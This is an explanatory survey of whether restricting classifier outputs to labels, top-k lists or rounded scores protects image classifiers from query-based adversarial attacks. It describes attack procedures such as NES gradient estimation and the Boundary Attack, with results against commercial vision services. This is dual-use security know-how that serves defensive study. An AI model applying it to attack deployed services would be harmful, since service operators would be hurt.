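# Label-only, top-k and rounded-confidence outputs as defenses against decision-based attacks

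## What a classifier can return and what an attacker wants from it

An image classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes. Many companies run such models as online services, where a customer sends an image and gets an answer without seeing the model's parameters. The operator can return a numerical score for every class or much less, such as a single label, a short list of likely classes, or scores rounded to a few digits. One reason to return less is security, because less detailed answers give less help to people looking for adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make the model err. Since 2017, researchers have run experiments to measure how much protection this provides, mostly on image classifiers.

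### From scores to an answer

A hypothetical classifier with five classes receives a photograph of a tiger cat. Its last layer computes one raw score, or logit, for each class: 4 for tiger cat, 3 for lynx, 2 for fox, 1 for dog and 0 for bus. The softmax function turns the logits into positive scores that sum to one by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Tiger cat contributes 54.60 to a total of 85.79, so its score is 0.6364. The label is the class with the highest score.

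People usually read these scores as confidence, but the formula doesn't guarantee that the model is correct on 64% of the images it scores at 0.64. Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is correct.

For this one photograph the service could return any of the following.

| Output format | Answer to the customer |
|---|---|
| All scores | tiger cat 0.6364, lynx 0.2341, fox 0.0861, dog 0.0317, bus 0.0117 |
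| Top-k, here with k = 2 | tiger cat 0.6364, lynx 0.2341 (or only the two names, in order) |
| Rounded confidence, here to one decimal | tiger cat 0.6, lynx 0.2, fox 0.1, dog 0.0, bus 0.0 |
| Label only | tiger cat |

Real services use several of these formats. *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveys 164 attacks on image classifiers. It gives a face-recognition tool that answers "match" or "mismatch" as an example of label-only output, often called the hard-label setting. Suya, Suri and colleagues consider top-k output with scores the most likely format on deployed services. Google's Cloud Vision service draws on tens of thousands of labels, and a score for each would be of little use to an ordinary customer. But according to Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient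 Hard-Label Attacks*, commercial vision services often reveal only the top label. Neither paper counts services, so it remains unclear which format is more common.

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) uses "label-only" for any ranked list of k classes without scores, as in photo apps that tag pictures, and treats the single label as the special case k = 1. Here the term means only the single label. A top-1 label returned with its score gives more information, because the score can change while the label stays the same.

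### What the attacker looks for

Deep networks can misclassify images that look normal to a person. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, describe how the image network VGG-19 might recognize a tiger cat perfectly but answer "bus" after a small, specific change to the pixel values. The changed image, which a person would still call a cat, is an adversarial example.

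The size of the change depends on how it is measured. The L2, or Euclidean, distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any pixel value. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three color values per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, shifting all 150,528 values by 0.05 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.05 and an L2 distance of about 19.4. Changing one value from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 on both measures. An image can therefore be close to the original on one measure and far on the other, so a result for L2 does not translate into a result for L-infinity.

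Attackers also differ in what they count as success. An untargeted attack may produce any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a wrong class that the attacker picked beforehand, which is harder. With only two classes, the goals coincide. In Ilyas and colleagues' version of the targeted task, the attacker is given an image x, a target class and a bound ε, and must find an image within L-infinity distance ε of x that the model assigns to the target class. Other researchers set no bound and look for the smallest change that works. When there is a bound, researchers report a success rate, the share of attacked images for which the attack finds an adversarial example within the bound. When the attack minimizes the change, they report the size of the change after a given number of queries.

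The number of queries is the attacker's main constraint, since every trial image requires a call to the service, which may charge for calls, limit their rate or flag them as suspicious. The query budget is the number of calls the attacker may make for one image. *GuidedRay* (2026), a paper on targeted attacks, defines the problem by a target class, a bound ε, a maximum of Q queries and at least one sample image that the model already assigns to the target class. That sample matters under label-only output because the attacker cannot tell whether a picture of a cat is becoming slightly more bus-like. The attacker therefore starts from a picture of a bus and works back toward the cat.

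Every possible image can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. The classifier divides this space into regions, one or more per class, and the decision boundary is the set of points where the top class changes. An adversarial example is a point close to the original image but on the wrong side of the boundary. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, divides attacks that use queries to search for such points into two types. Score-based attacks use the model's confidence scores or logits, while decision-based attacks use only the final label.

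### Why hiding scores looks like a defense

Someone with the model's parameters could compute a gradient, which gives the rate at which the target class's score rises as each pixel value increases. Moving the image slightly along the gradient raises its score for "bus". A customer of the service cannot compute the gradient but can estimate it from the scores.

Ilyas and colleagues make the estimate with a method named natural evolution strategies. The attacker draws a random noise pattern u of the same size as the image and submits two versions of the current image x, one with a small multiple σ of the pattern added and one with the same amount subtracted. If the target class t scores higher on the first version, the pattern points at least partly in a useful direction. The attacker repeats this for n patterns and weights each pattern by the difference that it produced:

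g = (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [P(t | x + σu) − P(t | x − σu)] · u

Here P(t | x) is the score of class t for image x, and the sum runs over the n patterns. The attacker then shifts each pixel value by a small fixed amount, up or down according to the sign of g, brings the result back within the allowed distance of the original, and repeats the process. With a budget of L queries and N queries per estimate, the attacker can take L/N steps.

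The attack depends on seeing small differences in the scores. Suppose the target for the cat photograph is "bus" and one noise pattern raises the bus logit from 0 to 0.01. The bus score then rises from 0.0117 to 0.0118. An attacker who receives four decimals can detect this change and combine many such changes into a usable direction. With the other output types, the attacker sees no change: output rounded to one decimal gives 0.0 both times, top-2 output omits "bus", and label-only output gives "tiger cat" both times. If the attacker replaces P in the formula with 1 when the label is "bus" and 0 otherwise, every difference in the sum is zero, so g is zero.

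Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, give the example of an image that a model scores at 99.9% airplane and 0.1% cat. A tiny change to the image slightly changes those percentages but leaves the label "airplane" unchanged. The label changes only at the decision boundary, and an attacker who starts from an ordinary photograph is usually some distance from it.

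This reasoning still shapes official advice. MITRE, which maintains the ATLAS catalog of attacks on AI systems, lists "Predictive AI Output Obfuscation" among the countermeasures in its July 2026 data. It advises operators to withhold confidence scores, logits, class rankings or labels, or make them less precise, where the application allows it. One stated purpose is to make black-box searches for adversarial examples harder. The software-security foundation OWASP recommends rounding confidence scores, reporting them as coarse ranges or removing them, under the name "obscure confidence". But OWASP's *Input threats* warns that attackers may still estimate confidence by submitting small variations of an input, and that the measure can be fragile if used alone.

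### The discard argument

An attack that needs only labels works equally well when the same model returns all its scores. The attacker reads the top class from each answer and ignores the numbers, so the attack makes the same queries and finds the same adversarial example. So for any query budget and any output format that includes the label, the best attack succeeds at least as often as the best label-only attack.

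Most outputs richer than a single label reveal the top class, but rounded scores may not. If a service rounds 0.44 and 0.36 to one decimal, both classes show 0.4, and the attacker cannot tell which scored higher unless the service lists them in order.

The argument also concerns the best possible attack, which need not be the best published one. Suya and colleagues found only one earlier attack designed for top-k scores, and built a stronger one by adapting Square Attack, a random search that normally uses all scores. In targeted attacks where the service returned the top class and its score, the new attack clearly beat the old one but still mostly lost to SignFlip, a decision-based attack that ignored the score. Extra information cannot have made the model harder to attack, so the result reflects how little work had gone into top-k attacks. The discard argument also doesn't establish how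 much scores help an attacker. The same paper shows that they can help a great deal. With 10,000 queries, attacks that used all scores succeeded almost every time, against 20% for the best label-only attack.

Decision-based attacks are especially effective against defenses that distort the scores but leave the top class unchanged, because the attacker can ignore the scores. A similar problem arises in privacy research on membership inference, where an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. A defense called MemGuard masks the confidence scores that such attacks use. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) reports that MemGuard stopped attacks that used confidence scores but had almost no effect on attacks that used only labels. The paper adds that defenses of this type cannot, by construction, prevent label-only attacks.

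### The unchanged-boundary argument

Whether an image is adversarial depends on the label that the model gives it and on its distance from the original. For an image x with correct label y, the adversarial examples within distance ε are all images x′ such that

distance(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y,

where f is the rule that takes an image to its top class. No score appears in this definition. An operator who stops printing scores leaves f as it was, and the decision boundary, the set of adversarial examples and the distance to the nearest one all stay the same.

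Goodfellow and Papernot give the example that every image the model classified as a cat before the restriction is still classified as a cat afterwards. The defender has only removed clues about where the errors lie. They and four co-authors repeated the point nine days later in OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017). Both texts use it to explain the failure of gradient masking, the family of defenses that deny the attacker a useful gradient without making the model classify more inputs correctly. An attacker can get around gradient masking with a transfer attack, which involves building adversarial examples on a surrogate model that the attacker controls and then trying them on the target.

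Goodfellow and Papernot conclude that hiding the gradient achieved nothing. Their conclusion depends on transfer attacks as well as on the decision boundary being unchanged. If finding an adversarial example through labels took a billion queries, and no surrogate model came close to the target, the examples would exist but hardly anyone would find them. Restricting the output can change how many queries the search takes. The success rate within a fixed number of queries may then drop sharply with no change in the model, so a low rate after 1,000 queries is weak evidence about the rate after 100,000. Adversarial training, by contrast, adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data and can move the boundary.

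### Where the arguments stop

Both arguments assume that the service applies one fixed rule f from images to labels and that the restriction only reduces how much of the result it returns. Some measures that look like output restrictions change the rule itself. For example, a service that answers at random near the boundary does not apply a single fixed f.

An operator can also merge classes. If tiger cat and lynx both become "cat", the boundary between them disappears, and so does every adversarial example that turned one into the other. The boundary with "bus" moves if the service adds up the scores of the merged classes before picking the top class, but stays where it is if the service picks the top class first and renames it afterwards. For an image that scores 0.3 for tiger cat, 0.3 for lynx and 0.4 for bus, adding first returns "cat", at 0.6, while renaming afterwards returns "bus".

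Abstention, a refusal to answer when the top score is too low, adds a region to the map. With a threshold of 0.7, the invented service would give no label for the cat photograph, whose top score is 0.6364. A targeted attacker now needs an image that the model assigns to "bus" with a score of at least 0.7, so some images that fooled the old service no longer qualify. Discarding scores does not undo this, because the threshold changes which images count as a success. An attacker who only wants to avoid a correct label may be content with a refusal, for instance where a content filter lets through whatever it cannot classify. It is also hard to make a service abstain on adversarial inputs in particular. NIST cites research showing that detecting adversarial examples is as difficult as building a model that withstands them.

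## Top-k scores, rankings and single labels tested on Inception-v3 and Google Cloud Vision

In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues ran an early experiment on how much a restricted output slows an attacker down. They attacked the same image classifier under three outputs: all scores, the top label with its score, and the top label alone. The classifier was Inception-v3, a Google network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes with 78% accuracy. For each test image, they ran a targeted attack toward a randomly drawn class, with an L-infinity distance of at most 0.05.

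### Gradients from random probes

All three attacks use natural evolution strategies (NES), the gradient estimate introduced in the previous section. NES works with the average score over a cloud of noisy images around x, in place of the score at x itself. Let u be a noise pattern whose entries are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and let E stand for the average over all such patterns. Then the gradient of the averaged score is

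∇E[P(t | x + σu)] = (1/σ) · E[P(t | x + σu) · u]

The right-hand side contains no derivative of the model, so an attacker can estimate it from queries alone. Pairing each pattern with its negative makes the estimate less noisy and gives the formula for g shown earlier.

For small σ, the difference between the two scores in a pair, divided by 2σ, is the slope of the score along u. That slope equals the dot product of the true gradient with u, so

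g ≈ (1/n) · Σ (∇P · u) u

To this approximation, the dot product of g with the true gradient is an average of squares, (1/n) · Σ (∇P · u)². It cannot be negative, so the estimate never points in a direction that decreases P.

The gradient estimate is still crude. Inception-v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels with three color values each, or 268,203 numbers. Ilyas and colleagues used 25 random directions and their negatives, 50 probes in all, which capture only about one ten-thousandth of the gradient's squared length. Measuring the slope separately for every color value would be far more accurate, but would take 536,406 queries for a single gradient. NES gives poorer directions but needs far fewer queries per step, so the attack can take many steps. The attack also adds momentum, which carries part of the earlier estimates into each new step.

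### Keeping the target class on the list

A short top-k list for the cat photograph omits "bus", so Ilyas and colleagues start their attack from a picture of a bus, where the score for "bus" is visible.

1. The attacker takes a photograph that the model labels "bus" and clips its pixel values so that none differs from the cat photograph by more than 0.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, this alters the bus picture only where the two images differ by more than half the scale.
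2. The attacker estimates the gradient of the bus score with NES and takes a step that raises the score, staying within the allowed distance of the cat photograph.
3. If "bus" has dropped off the returned list, the attacker tries a smaller step. If even the smallest step fails, the attacker gives back the last reduction in distance and tries one half as large.
4. If "bus" is still on the list, the attacker reduces the allowed distance by 0.001 and returns to step 2.
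5. The attack ends when the allowed distance has reached 0.05 and "bus" is the top label.

Shrinking the distance makes the picture more cat-like and tends to lower the bus score, while the gradient steps raise the score again. Without the gradient steps, "bus" would soon drop off the list and the attacker could not move the picture any closer to the original. The Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues developed at the same time, also moves from an image of the target class toward the original, but it needs no scores.

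### A substitute for the missing score

If the service returns only class names, step 2 has nothing to work with. Ilyas and colleagues replace the score with a measure of how firmly the image sits in the target class. The attacker makes many copies of the image, adds a little random noise to each, and checks where the target class appears in each answer. A copy earns k points if the target comes first, k − 1 if it comes second, and so on down to 1 point for the last visible place and 0 if the target is missing. The average over m copies is the substitute score:

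S(x) = (1/m) · Σ R(x + noise)

Here R is the number of points. Suppose a service lists three names and the attacker sends four noisy copies. If "bus" ranks first for two copies, ranks second for one and is missing for one, the substitute score is (3 + 3 + 2 + 0)/4 = 2. When the service returns a single label, the score is the share of copies labeled "bus".

Under label-only output, the noisy copies are not enough to give a nonzero NES estimate away from the decision boundary. Ilyas and colleagues changed each pixel value by at most 0.001, so for an image well inside the bus region, the classifier labels every copy "bus", all the substitute scores equal 1, and the estimated gradient is zero. The score is informative only near the boundary, where some copies fall on each side. Shrinking the allowed distance also helps here, because it keeps the image close to that boundary.

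The substitute is also noisy. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 copies per score. If half of all possible copies would return "bus", the share in a sample of 50 is typically off by 7 percentage points.

### What each restriction cost

The top-k and label-only attacks accept any k, but Ilyas and colleagues tested them on Inception-v3 with k = 1, the hardest case. They ran the label-only attack on 100 images and the other two on 1,000. The last column below divides the median query count by the number of queries needed for one gradient estimate.

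| Output | Images | Success rate | Median queries | Gradient estimates (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 | 231 |
| Top label and its score | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 | 992 |
| Label only | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million | 1,080 |

Hiding 999 of the 1,000 scores multiplied the median by 4.3. Hiding the last one multiplied it by a further 54.

The last column accounts for most of that second jump. With a visible score, one gradient estimate takes 50 queries. Without it, each of the 50 probes needs its own 50 noisy copies, which makes 2,500 queries. The two attacks that start from an image of the target class took about the same number of steps, and the label-only attack paid roughly 50 times as much for each. (The division is rough, since some queries go to checking whether the target class is still on the list.)

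The smaller increase, from all scores to one, comes instead from where the attack starts. An attacker who sees all the scores starts at the original photograph, within the allowed distance. An attacker who sees fewer starts at a distance of 0.5 and has to reduce it to 0.05, which takes at least 450 rounds at the published setting of 0.001 per round. Those rounds use at least 22,500 queries, about twice as many as the whole attack needs when all scores are visible.

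The query counts are more informative than the success rates. With 100 images, a rate of 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so the experiment can hardly distinguish it from 93.6%. Ilyas and colleagues also deliberately set high query limits to see how many queries each attack would need. Under a limit of 50,000 queries per image, the label-only attack would have stopped after 20 gradient estimates and probably failed almost every time.

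The figure of 2.7 million queries applies to one algorithm, not to label-only attacks in general, and using 50 copies per probe was a choice. The attacker could spend the same 2,500 queries on 2,500 different probes and read one label from each, which would explore far more directions. Later label-only attacks do something like this and need far fewer queries. Suya and colleagues found SignFlip mostly ahead of the top-k attacks with a limit of only 100,000 queries. In *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2025) use the edges in the target image to guide the early part of a targeted label-only attack. They report nearly 70% fewer queries than the leading methods at the time when the query budget is small.

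Attacks that use all scores also need fewer queries than they once did, so these figures overstate how much the gap between the outputs has closed. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced SimBA, which changes the image along one random direction at a time and keeps the change if the score moves the right way. In targeted attacks on another ImageNet network, SimBA needed an average of 7,899 queries, compared with 20,614 for NES.

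### Skiers labeled as a dog

Ilyas and colleagues also tried the top-k attack on Google Cloud Vision, which was harder to attack than Inception-v3. Nobody outside Google had a full list of its labels, and the number it returned varied from picture to picture. The scores did not add up to one and appeared to be neither probabilities nor logits.

None of this stops the attack. NES needs a number that rises as the image becomes more dog-like, but that number doesn't have to be a probability. Step 3 only checks whether the target is on the list, however long the list is.

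The original photograph showed skiers, and the service returned labels such as "skiing" and "ski". Ilyas and colleagues chose "dog" as the target and started from a photograph of a dog. The final picture looked like the skiers, but the service labeled it "Dog" at 91% and "Dog Like Mammal" at 87%. "Snow" came next at 84%, followed by several other winter labels, so the service still recognized most of the scene.

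This example, one picture with one target, was the first to show that a targeted attack on a commercial service with top-k output was possible. It gives no success rate, and Ilyas and colleagues don't report how many queries it took or how many other pictures they tried. The allowed distance was 0.1, twice the bound in the Inception-v3 experiment. The service also returned scores, so the example doesn't show whether the attack would work against label-only output. An earlier version of the paper, *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), also includes one untargeted example, in which the attack took a picture of a rifle and lowered the highest score among gun-related labels until none of them appeared.

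Later experiments on the same service used more pictures, though only for untargeted attacks. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* tested SimBA on 50 random images, where the goal was to remove each image's top three labels using the scores that the service returned. SimBA succeeded on about 70% of the images within 5,000 calls. A label-only attack succeeded on 25% with the same number of calls, but its successes also had to stay within the largest L2 distance that SimBA had needed. This is evidence that visible scores help attackers against a real service, but it compares only two algorithms on 50 images, and a better label-only attack could easily change the size of the gap.

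*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) builds each trial image using 20 surrogate models at once and uses the target's answers only to adjust each surrogate's weight. On 100 images that Google Cloud Vision had labeled correctly, the method changed the top label for 91%, with an average of 2.9 queries per image and an L-infinity distance of 12/255, or about 0.047. Any new top label counted as a success, so some of these changes may not be real errors, since the service returns both "Dog" and "Dog Like Mammal".

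With so few queries, the attacker learns almost nothing from the service, so hiding scores withholds little information. The same paper tested this on models that returned only labels. Its method prepared a fixed sequence of images in advance, using an additional model as a stand-in for the target, and submitted them one by one until the label changed to the chosen class. This worked almost every time on five of six ImageNet models. On the sixth, a vision transformer whose design differed greatly from most of the surrogates, success rose from 18% on the first image to 63% by the end of the sequence. These results depend on good surrogates, which are easy to find for ImageNet but may not exist for a specialized service.

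Google has not adopted a stricter output format since. Google Cloud's documentation for label detection shows scores with eight decimals, such as 0.87294734 for "Street". The caller sets the maximum number of labels, which defaults to 10.

### What a longer list gives an attacker

Returning scores for more classes gives an untargeted attack little extra help. Suya and colleagues point out that most untargeted attacks need only the score of the correct class, which is the top class until the attack succeeds. These attacks therefore run unchanged with k = 1, even if they were written to use all scores.

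In a targeted attack, k determines which classes the attacker can see in the output for the original photograph. In the tiger cat example, top-2 output includes "lynx" at 0.2341. An attacker who wants "lynx" can therefore start from the cat photograph and raise that score, instead of starting from a picture of a lynx and altering it step by step until it resembles the cat photograph. To do the same for "bus", the attacker would need k = 5.

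Du, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks*, choose their target from the classes in the top-k list. They start from a plain gray image and don't require the result to resemble anything, which makes their task easier than finding a usual adversarial example. With the top 20 scores of Inception-v3 visible, "whistle" ranked fifth for the gray image, at 1.21%, and the attack raised it to first within 10,820 queries. With all scores visible, the same approach needed an average of 1,701 queries across all 1,000 classes. They explain that with a short list the attacker has to take small steps, because a large one can push the target off the list.

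They also attacked two commercial services, again with a single example each. On Clarifai's food-recognition service, they raised "apple" from thirteenth place to a score of 90% with about 5,000 queries. Baidu's animal-recognition service returned only five labels, and its top answer for the gray image was "non-animal". They first lowered that label's score until it left the list, then picked "purple heron" from the five labels then on the list and raised its score.

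Showing the top 10 scores instead of only the top one seems to have made little difference to Ilyas and colleagues' attack when the target was a random class not on the list. In the 2017 version of their paper, the attack with the top 10 scores succeeded on 95.5% of images and took 104,342 queries on average, 4.2 times the average with all scores visible. In the 2018 version, the median number of queries with only the top score visible was 4.3 times the median with all scores. The comparison is rough because one ratio uses averages and the other medians, and the attack may have changed between versions, so a controlled test could give a different result.

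A better algorithm might also use the top-k list more effectively. When Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to top-k scores, copying the NES rule for when to shrink the distance made the attack worse. They had to set a threshold for shrinking and halve it whenever ten attempts in a row failed. In *GSBA^K* (2025), "top-K" refers to the attack's goal of changing all of the model's K highest classes, not to how many classes the service reveals.

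### Rankings without scores

Some services return a ranked list of labels without scores. Ilyas and colleagues designed the points system for this case, but they tested it only with k = 1, so their results don't show how much the order of the other labels helps an attacker.

In principle, order alone is enough to estimate a gradient. *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback* (2023) gives a method for when someone can rank several inputs from best to worst but cannot score them. It adds a different noise pattern to each input, subtracts the better pattern from the worse one in every ranked pair, and averages the differences. A step in the opposite direction of that average leads toward better inputs. A classifier's list ranks classes for one image, so an attacker would have to submit several noisy images and order them by the place of "bus" in each list. Images with "bus" in the same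 place would tie, as would all images whose lists omit it. A longer list leaves fewer ties, so k matters more when the scores are hidden.

The most direct measurements come from image search, where a customer submits a picture and gets back a list of similar products. *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) altered the submitted picture so that a chosen set of products would appear in a chosen order, as a dishonest seller might want. The attack receives only the order of the visible products. Each pair of chosen products scores +1 if it is in the desired order and −1 if it isn't or if either product has dropped off the list. NES, or a close relative of it, uses the average over all pairs as its score, with 1,000 queries per attack. An average of 0 means that half the pairs are in the desired order, as they would be by chance, and 1 means that all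 of them are.

Zhou and colleagues varied the length of the visible list. The figures below are for NES on photographs of products sold online, with an L-infinity distance of 4/255.

| Products to reorder | Whole ranking visible | 50 visible | Only as many visible as the attacker wants to reorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.283 | 0.283 | 0.139 |
| 10 | 0.351 | 0.295 | 0.097 |
| 25 | 0.259 | 0.136 | 0.027 |

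For five products, seeing the top 50 places worked as well as seeing the full ranking, while seeing only the top five halved the score. For 25 products, even the top 50 places were not enough to match the full ranking. Part of the drop comes from the scoring rule, which penalizes products that fall off a short list, something that cannot happen when the full ranking is visible. The table therefore combines the effects of a harder task and less information.

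Zhou and colleagues then tried the attack on JD SnapShop, the image search of a large Chinese online retailer, which returned 50 products and allowed each user 500 queries a day. With 100 queries per attack and an L-infinity distance of 1/255, the attack reached an average score of 0.187 for ten products, meaning that about 59% of the pairs were in the desired order. For 25 products the average was 0.039, barely better than chance.

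## The Boundary Attack on ImageNet models and Clarifai

The Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues published in December 2017, uses only the label that the model returns. It starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves that image toward the original by trial and error, checking the label at each trial. The label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues, by contrast, used most of its 2.7 million queries to build a stand-in for the score that the model no longer returned. Brendel and colleagues present the Boundary Attack as the first effective decision-based attack for deep networks trained on natural images such as ImageNet's.

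### How the attack moves

An untargeted attack can start from noise, with every color value drawn at random from the full range. If the model gives the noise the same label as the original image, the attacker draws again. A targeted attack starts from any image that the model assigns to the target class.

Let o be the original image, x the current image and d the L2 distance between them. One step of the attack works as follows.

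1. The attacker draws a random noise pattern from a bell curve, scales it to length δ · d and adds it to x.
2. The attacker moves the result straight toward or away from o until its distance from o is d again. The image has now moved sideways, along a sphere centered on the original.
3. The attacker moves the image toward o by a small share ε of the distance, which leaves a distance of (1 − ε) · d.
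4. If the model still misclassifies the new image, it replaces x. If not, the attacker discards it and tries again from x.

Clipping keeps all pixel values within the valid range. Since every accepted step shortens the distance, the attacker can stop at any time and keep the current image.

Without sideways moves, the attack would soon get stuck at the decision boundary, where any further step toward the original image restores the correct label. The attack moves sideways to look for a place where the boundary is closer to the original.

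"Misclassifies" in step 4 can stand for any yes-or-no test of the model's answer. For instance, an attacker who sees a list of k classes could require that the correct class be missing from the list.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose an image has only two pixel values, measured as differences from the original, so the original is the point (0, 0). The model gives a wrong label wherever the first value is greater than 3. The decision boundary is then a vertical line, and the closest adversarial examples lie just beyond (3, 0), about 3 from the original.

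The attack starts at a distance of 5, in a direction 50 degrees above the horizontal axis. In two dimensions, a sideways step can only go clockwise or counterclockwise around a circle. Each sideways step turns by 10 degrees, and each inward step reduces the distance by 10%.

| Try | Direction after sideways step | First value after sideways step | First value after inward step | Result | Distance afterward |
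|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60° | 2.50 | not tried | rejected | 5.00 |
| 2 | 40° | 3.83 | 3.45 | accepted | 4.50 |
| 3 | 30° | 3.90 | 3.51 | accepted | 4.05 |
| 4 | 40° | 3.10 | 2.79 | rejected | 4.05 |
| 5 | 20° | 3.81 | 3.43 | accepted | 3.65 |
| 6 | 10° | 3.59 | 3.23 | accepted | 3.28 |

Try 1 turned the wrong way and crossed the boundary at once. In try 4, the sideways step did not cross the boundary, but the inward step did. After try 6, an inward step of 10% cannot succeed, because it would reduce the distance to 2.95, and every point that close to the original has the correct label. Turning to 0 degrees and moving inward by 5% still works and brings the distance to 3.12.

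### How the step sizes adapt

The attack therefore has to adjust its step sizes. Brendel and colleagues test the sideways point before moving inward, so they can measure one success rate for the sideways step and another for the complete step. If far fewer than half of the sideways points are still misclassified, they reduce δ, and if the share is close to half or higher, they increase it. They adjust ε in the same way, using the success rate of the complete step and a lower threshold, such as 25%. The attack has converged when ε approaches zero.

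In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) describe a variant that draws several candidates per round, keeps the misclassified one closest to the original, and targets about 50% for both rates. Foolbox, the software library that contains the reference version, starts both step sizes at 1% of the current distance. It multiplies or divides them by 1.5 and stops when ε falls below 10⁻⁷.

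The target of one half comes from symmetry. Suppose the current image lies on a flat boundary. Any noise pattern is as likely as its negative, and if one moves the image to the wrong-label side, the other moves it to the correct-label side, so about half of small sideways steps should stay adversarial. A much lower share suggests that the steps are long enough to run into bends in the boundary. Shorter steps help because a smooth boundary is closer to flat over short distances. A much higher share means the image is well inside the wrong region and can take longer steps.

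The half-and-half rule does not hold at the closest point. In the example, a sideways step in either direction from an image just beyond (3, 0) crosses the boundary, because the circle curves back toward the original on both sides. The share of successful sideways steps drops toward zero, and the attack shrinks its steps until it stops.

Recent measurements make the flat-boundary assumption more plausible for random steps. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the boundary bends near 50 test images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. The boundary was much flatter along random directions than along directions chosen to reach it quickly. The Boundary Attack draws its noise at random, so its sideways steps should mostly run along the flatter directions. However, the measurements don't cover ImageNet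 pictures, which have far more pixels.

High dimension is what makes the attack slow. A 224-by-224 color image has 150,528 values, and a random direction in that space typically has only 1/388 of its length along any one chosen direction, such as the one leading straight away from the boundary. (388 is the square root of 150,528.) A sideways step therefore buys very little room for an inward step. If the boundary is flat and D is the shortest distance to it from the original, the room that a typical successful sideways step leaves is at most about

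ε ≈ (δ / 388) · (d / D)

The attack makes fast progress at first and then slows down sharply. With δ at 1%, an image 100 times as far away as necessary can move inward by about 0.26% of its distance per step, while one twice as far away as necessary can move inward by about 0.005%.

### Results on ImageNet models

Brendel and colleagues compared the Boundary Attack with three gradient-based attacks, all of which need the model's parameters. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes one gradient and moves along its sign. DeepFool repeatedly treats the model as linear and steps to the nearest boundary. Carlini and Wagner's attack runs a long optimization to find the smallest change. The table gives results for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, an ImageNet network. The size of each change is the squared difference averaged over all pixel values, which are scaled from 0 to 1, and the table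 gives the median over 250 images. It also gives the average number of forward passes (model calls) and backward passes (gradient computations) over 20 images.

| Attack | Median squared change | Passes through the network |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 10 × 10⁻⁷ | not reported |
| DeepFool | 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ | 7 forward, 37 backward |
| Carlini and Wagner | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 16,000 forward, 16,000 backward |
| Boundary Attack | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 million forward |

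Measured by L2 distance, the square root of these figures, the Boundary Attack's changes were about 15% larger than DeepFool's and a third smaller than Carlini and Wagner's. Carlini and Wagner's attack ran with its default settings and might have done better with tuning. The Boundary Attack also came second to DeepFool on VGG-19 and Inception-v3. An attacker who saw only labels therefore found adversarial examples about as close to the original images as those found with full access to the model.

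The Boundary Attack needed 1.2 million forward passes for one image, 75 times as many as Carlini and Wagner's attack. That is a lot of calls to a service, although a customer couldn't use Carlini and Wagner's attack instead, because it also needs backward passes, which services don't offer.

Most of those calls go into shrinking a change that is already tiny. A median squared change of 10⁻⁷ corresponds to about 0.08 of one level on the usual 0 to 255 scale. An ordinary image file couldn't store such a change unless it were concentrated in a small share of the pixel values. Brendel and colleagues also published figures showing how one untargeted attack progressed, and the last column below gives their figures in levels.

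| Model calls | Mean squared change | Typical change per color value, in levels of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 95 |
| 1,053 | 0.0080 | 23 |
| 1,828 | 0.00056 | 6 |
| 5,601 | 0.000077 | 2.2 |
| 42,213 | 0.0000061 | 0.6 |
| 200,667 | 0.0000012 | 0.3 |

After a few thousand calls the change is already hard to see. This early part of the curve is the relevant part for judging whether label-only output protects a service, because an attacker has little reason to continue to convergence. However, the curve comes from a single run. A plot of 12 other images has the same steep early drop, but Brendel and colleagues report no success rate for a fixed number of calls.

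The attack doesn't always end at the closest adversarial example. Ten runs on the same image led to two different solutions, one with about twice the squared change of the other. The difference hardly matters to an attacker, because both changes are far too small to see.

Targeted attacks ended farther from the original image than untargeted ones. On VGG-19, the median squared change was 99 × 10⁻⁷ for targeted attacks and 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ for untargeted ones, so the distance was almost six times as large. Carlini and Wagner's attack reached 57 × 10⁻⁷ on the same targeted task. In the published example, the attack gradually changes a picture of a Dalmatian into one of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 calls to the model, people see only a cat, but the model still classifies the image as a Dalmatian.

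### The attack on a smaller query budget

*Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018) directly compares the Boundary Attack with the label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues, using the same 1,000 images and random target classes against Inception-v3. With a limit of 15,000 queries, the Boundary Attack succeeded on 33% of the images and Ilyas and colleagues' attack on none. Without the limit, Ilyas and colleagues' attack needed a median of 2.48 million queries.

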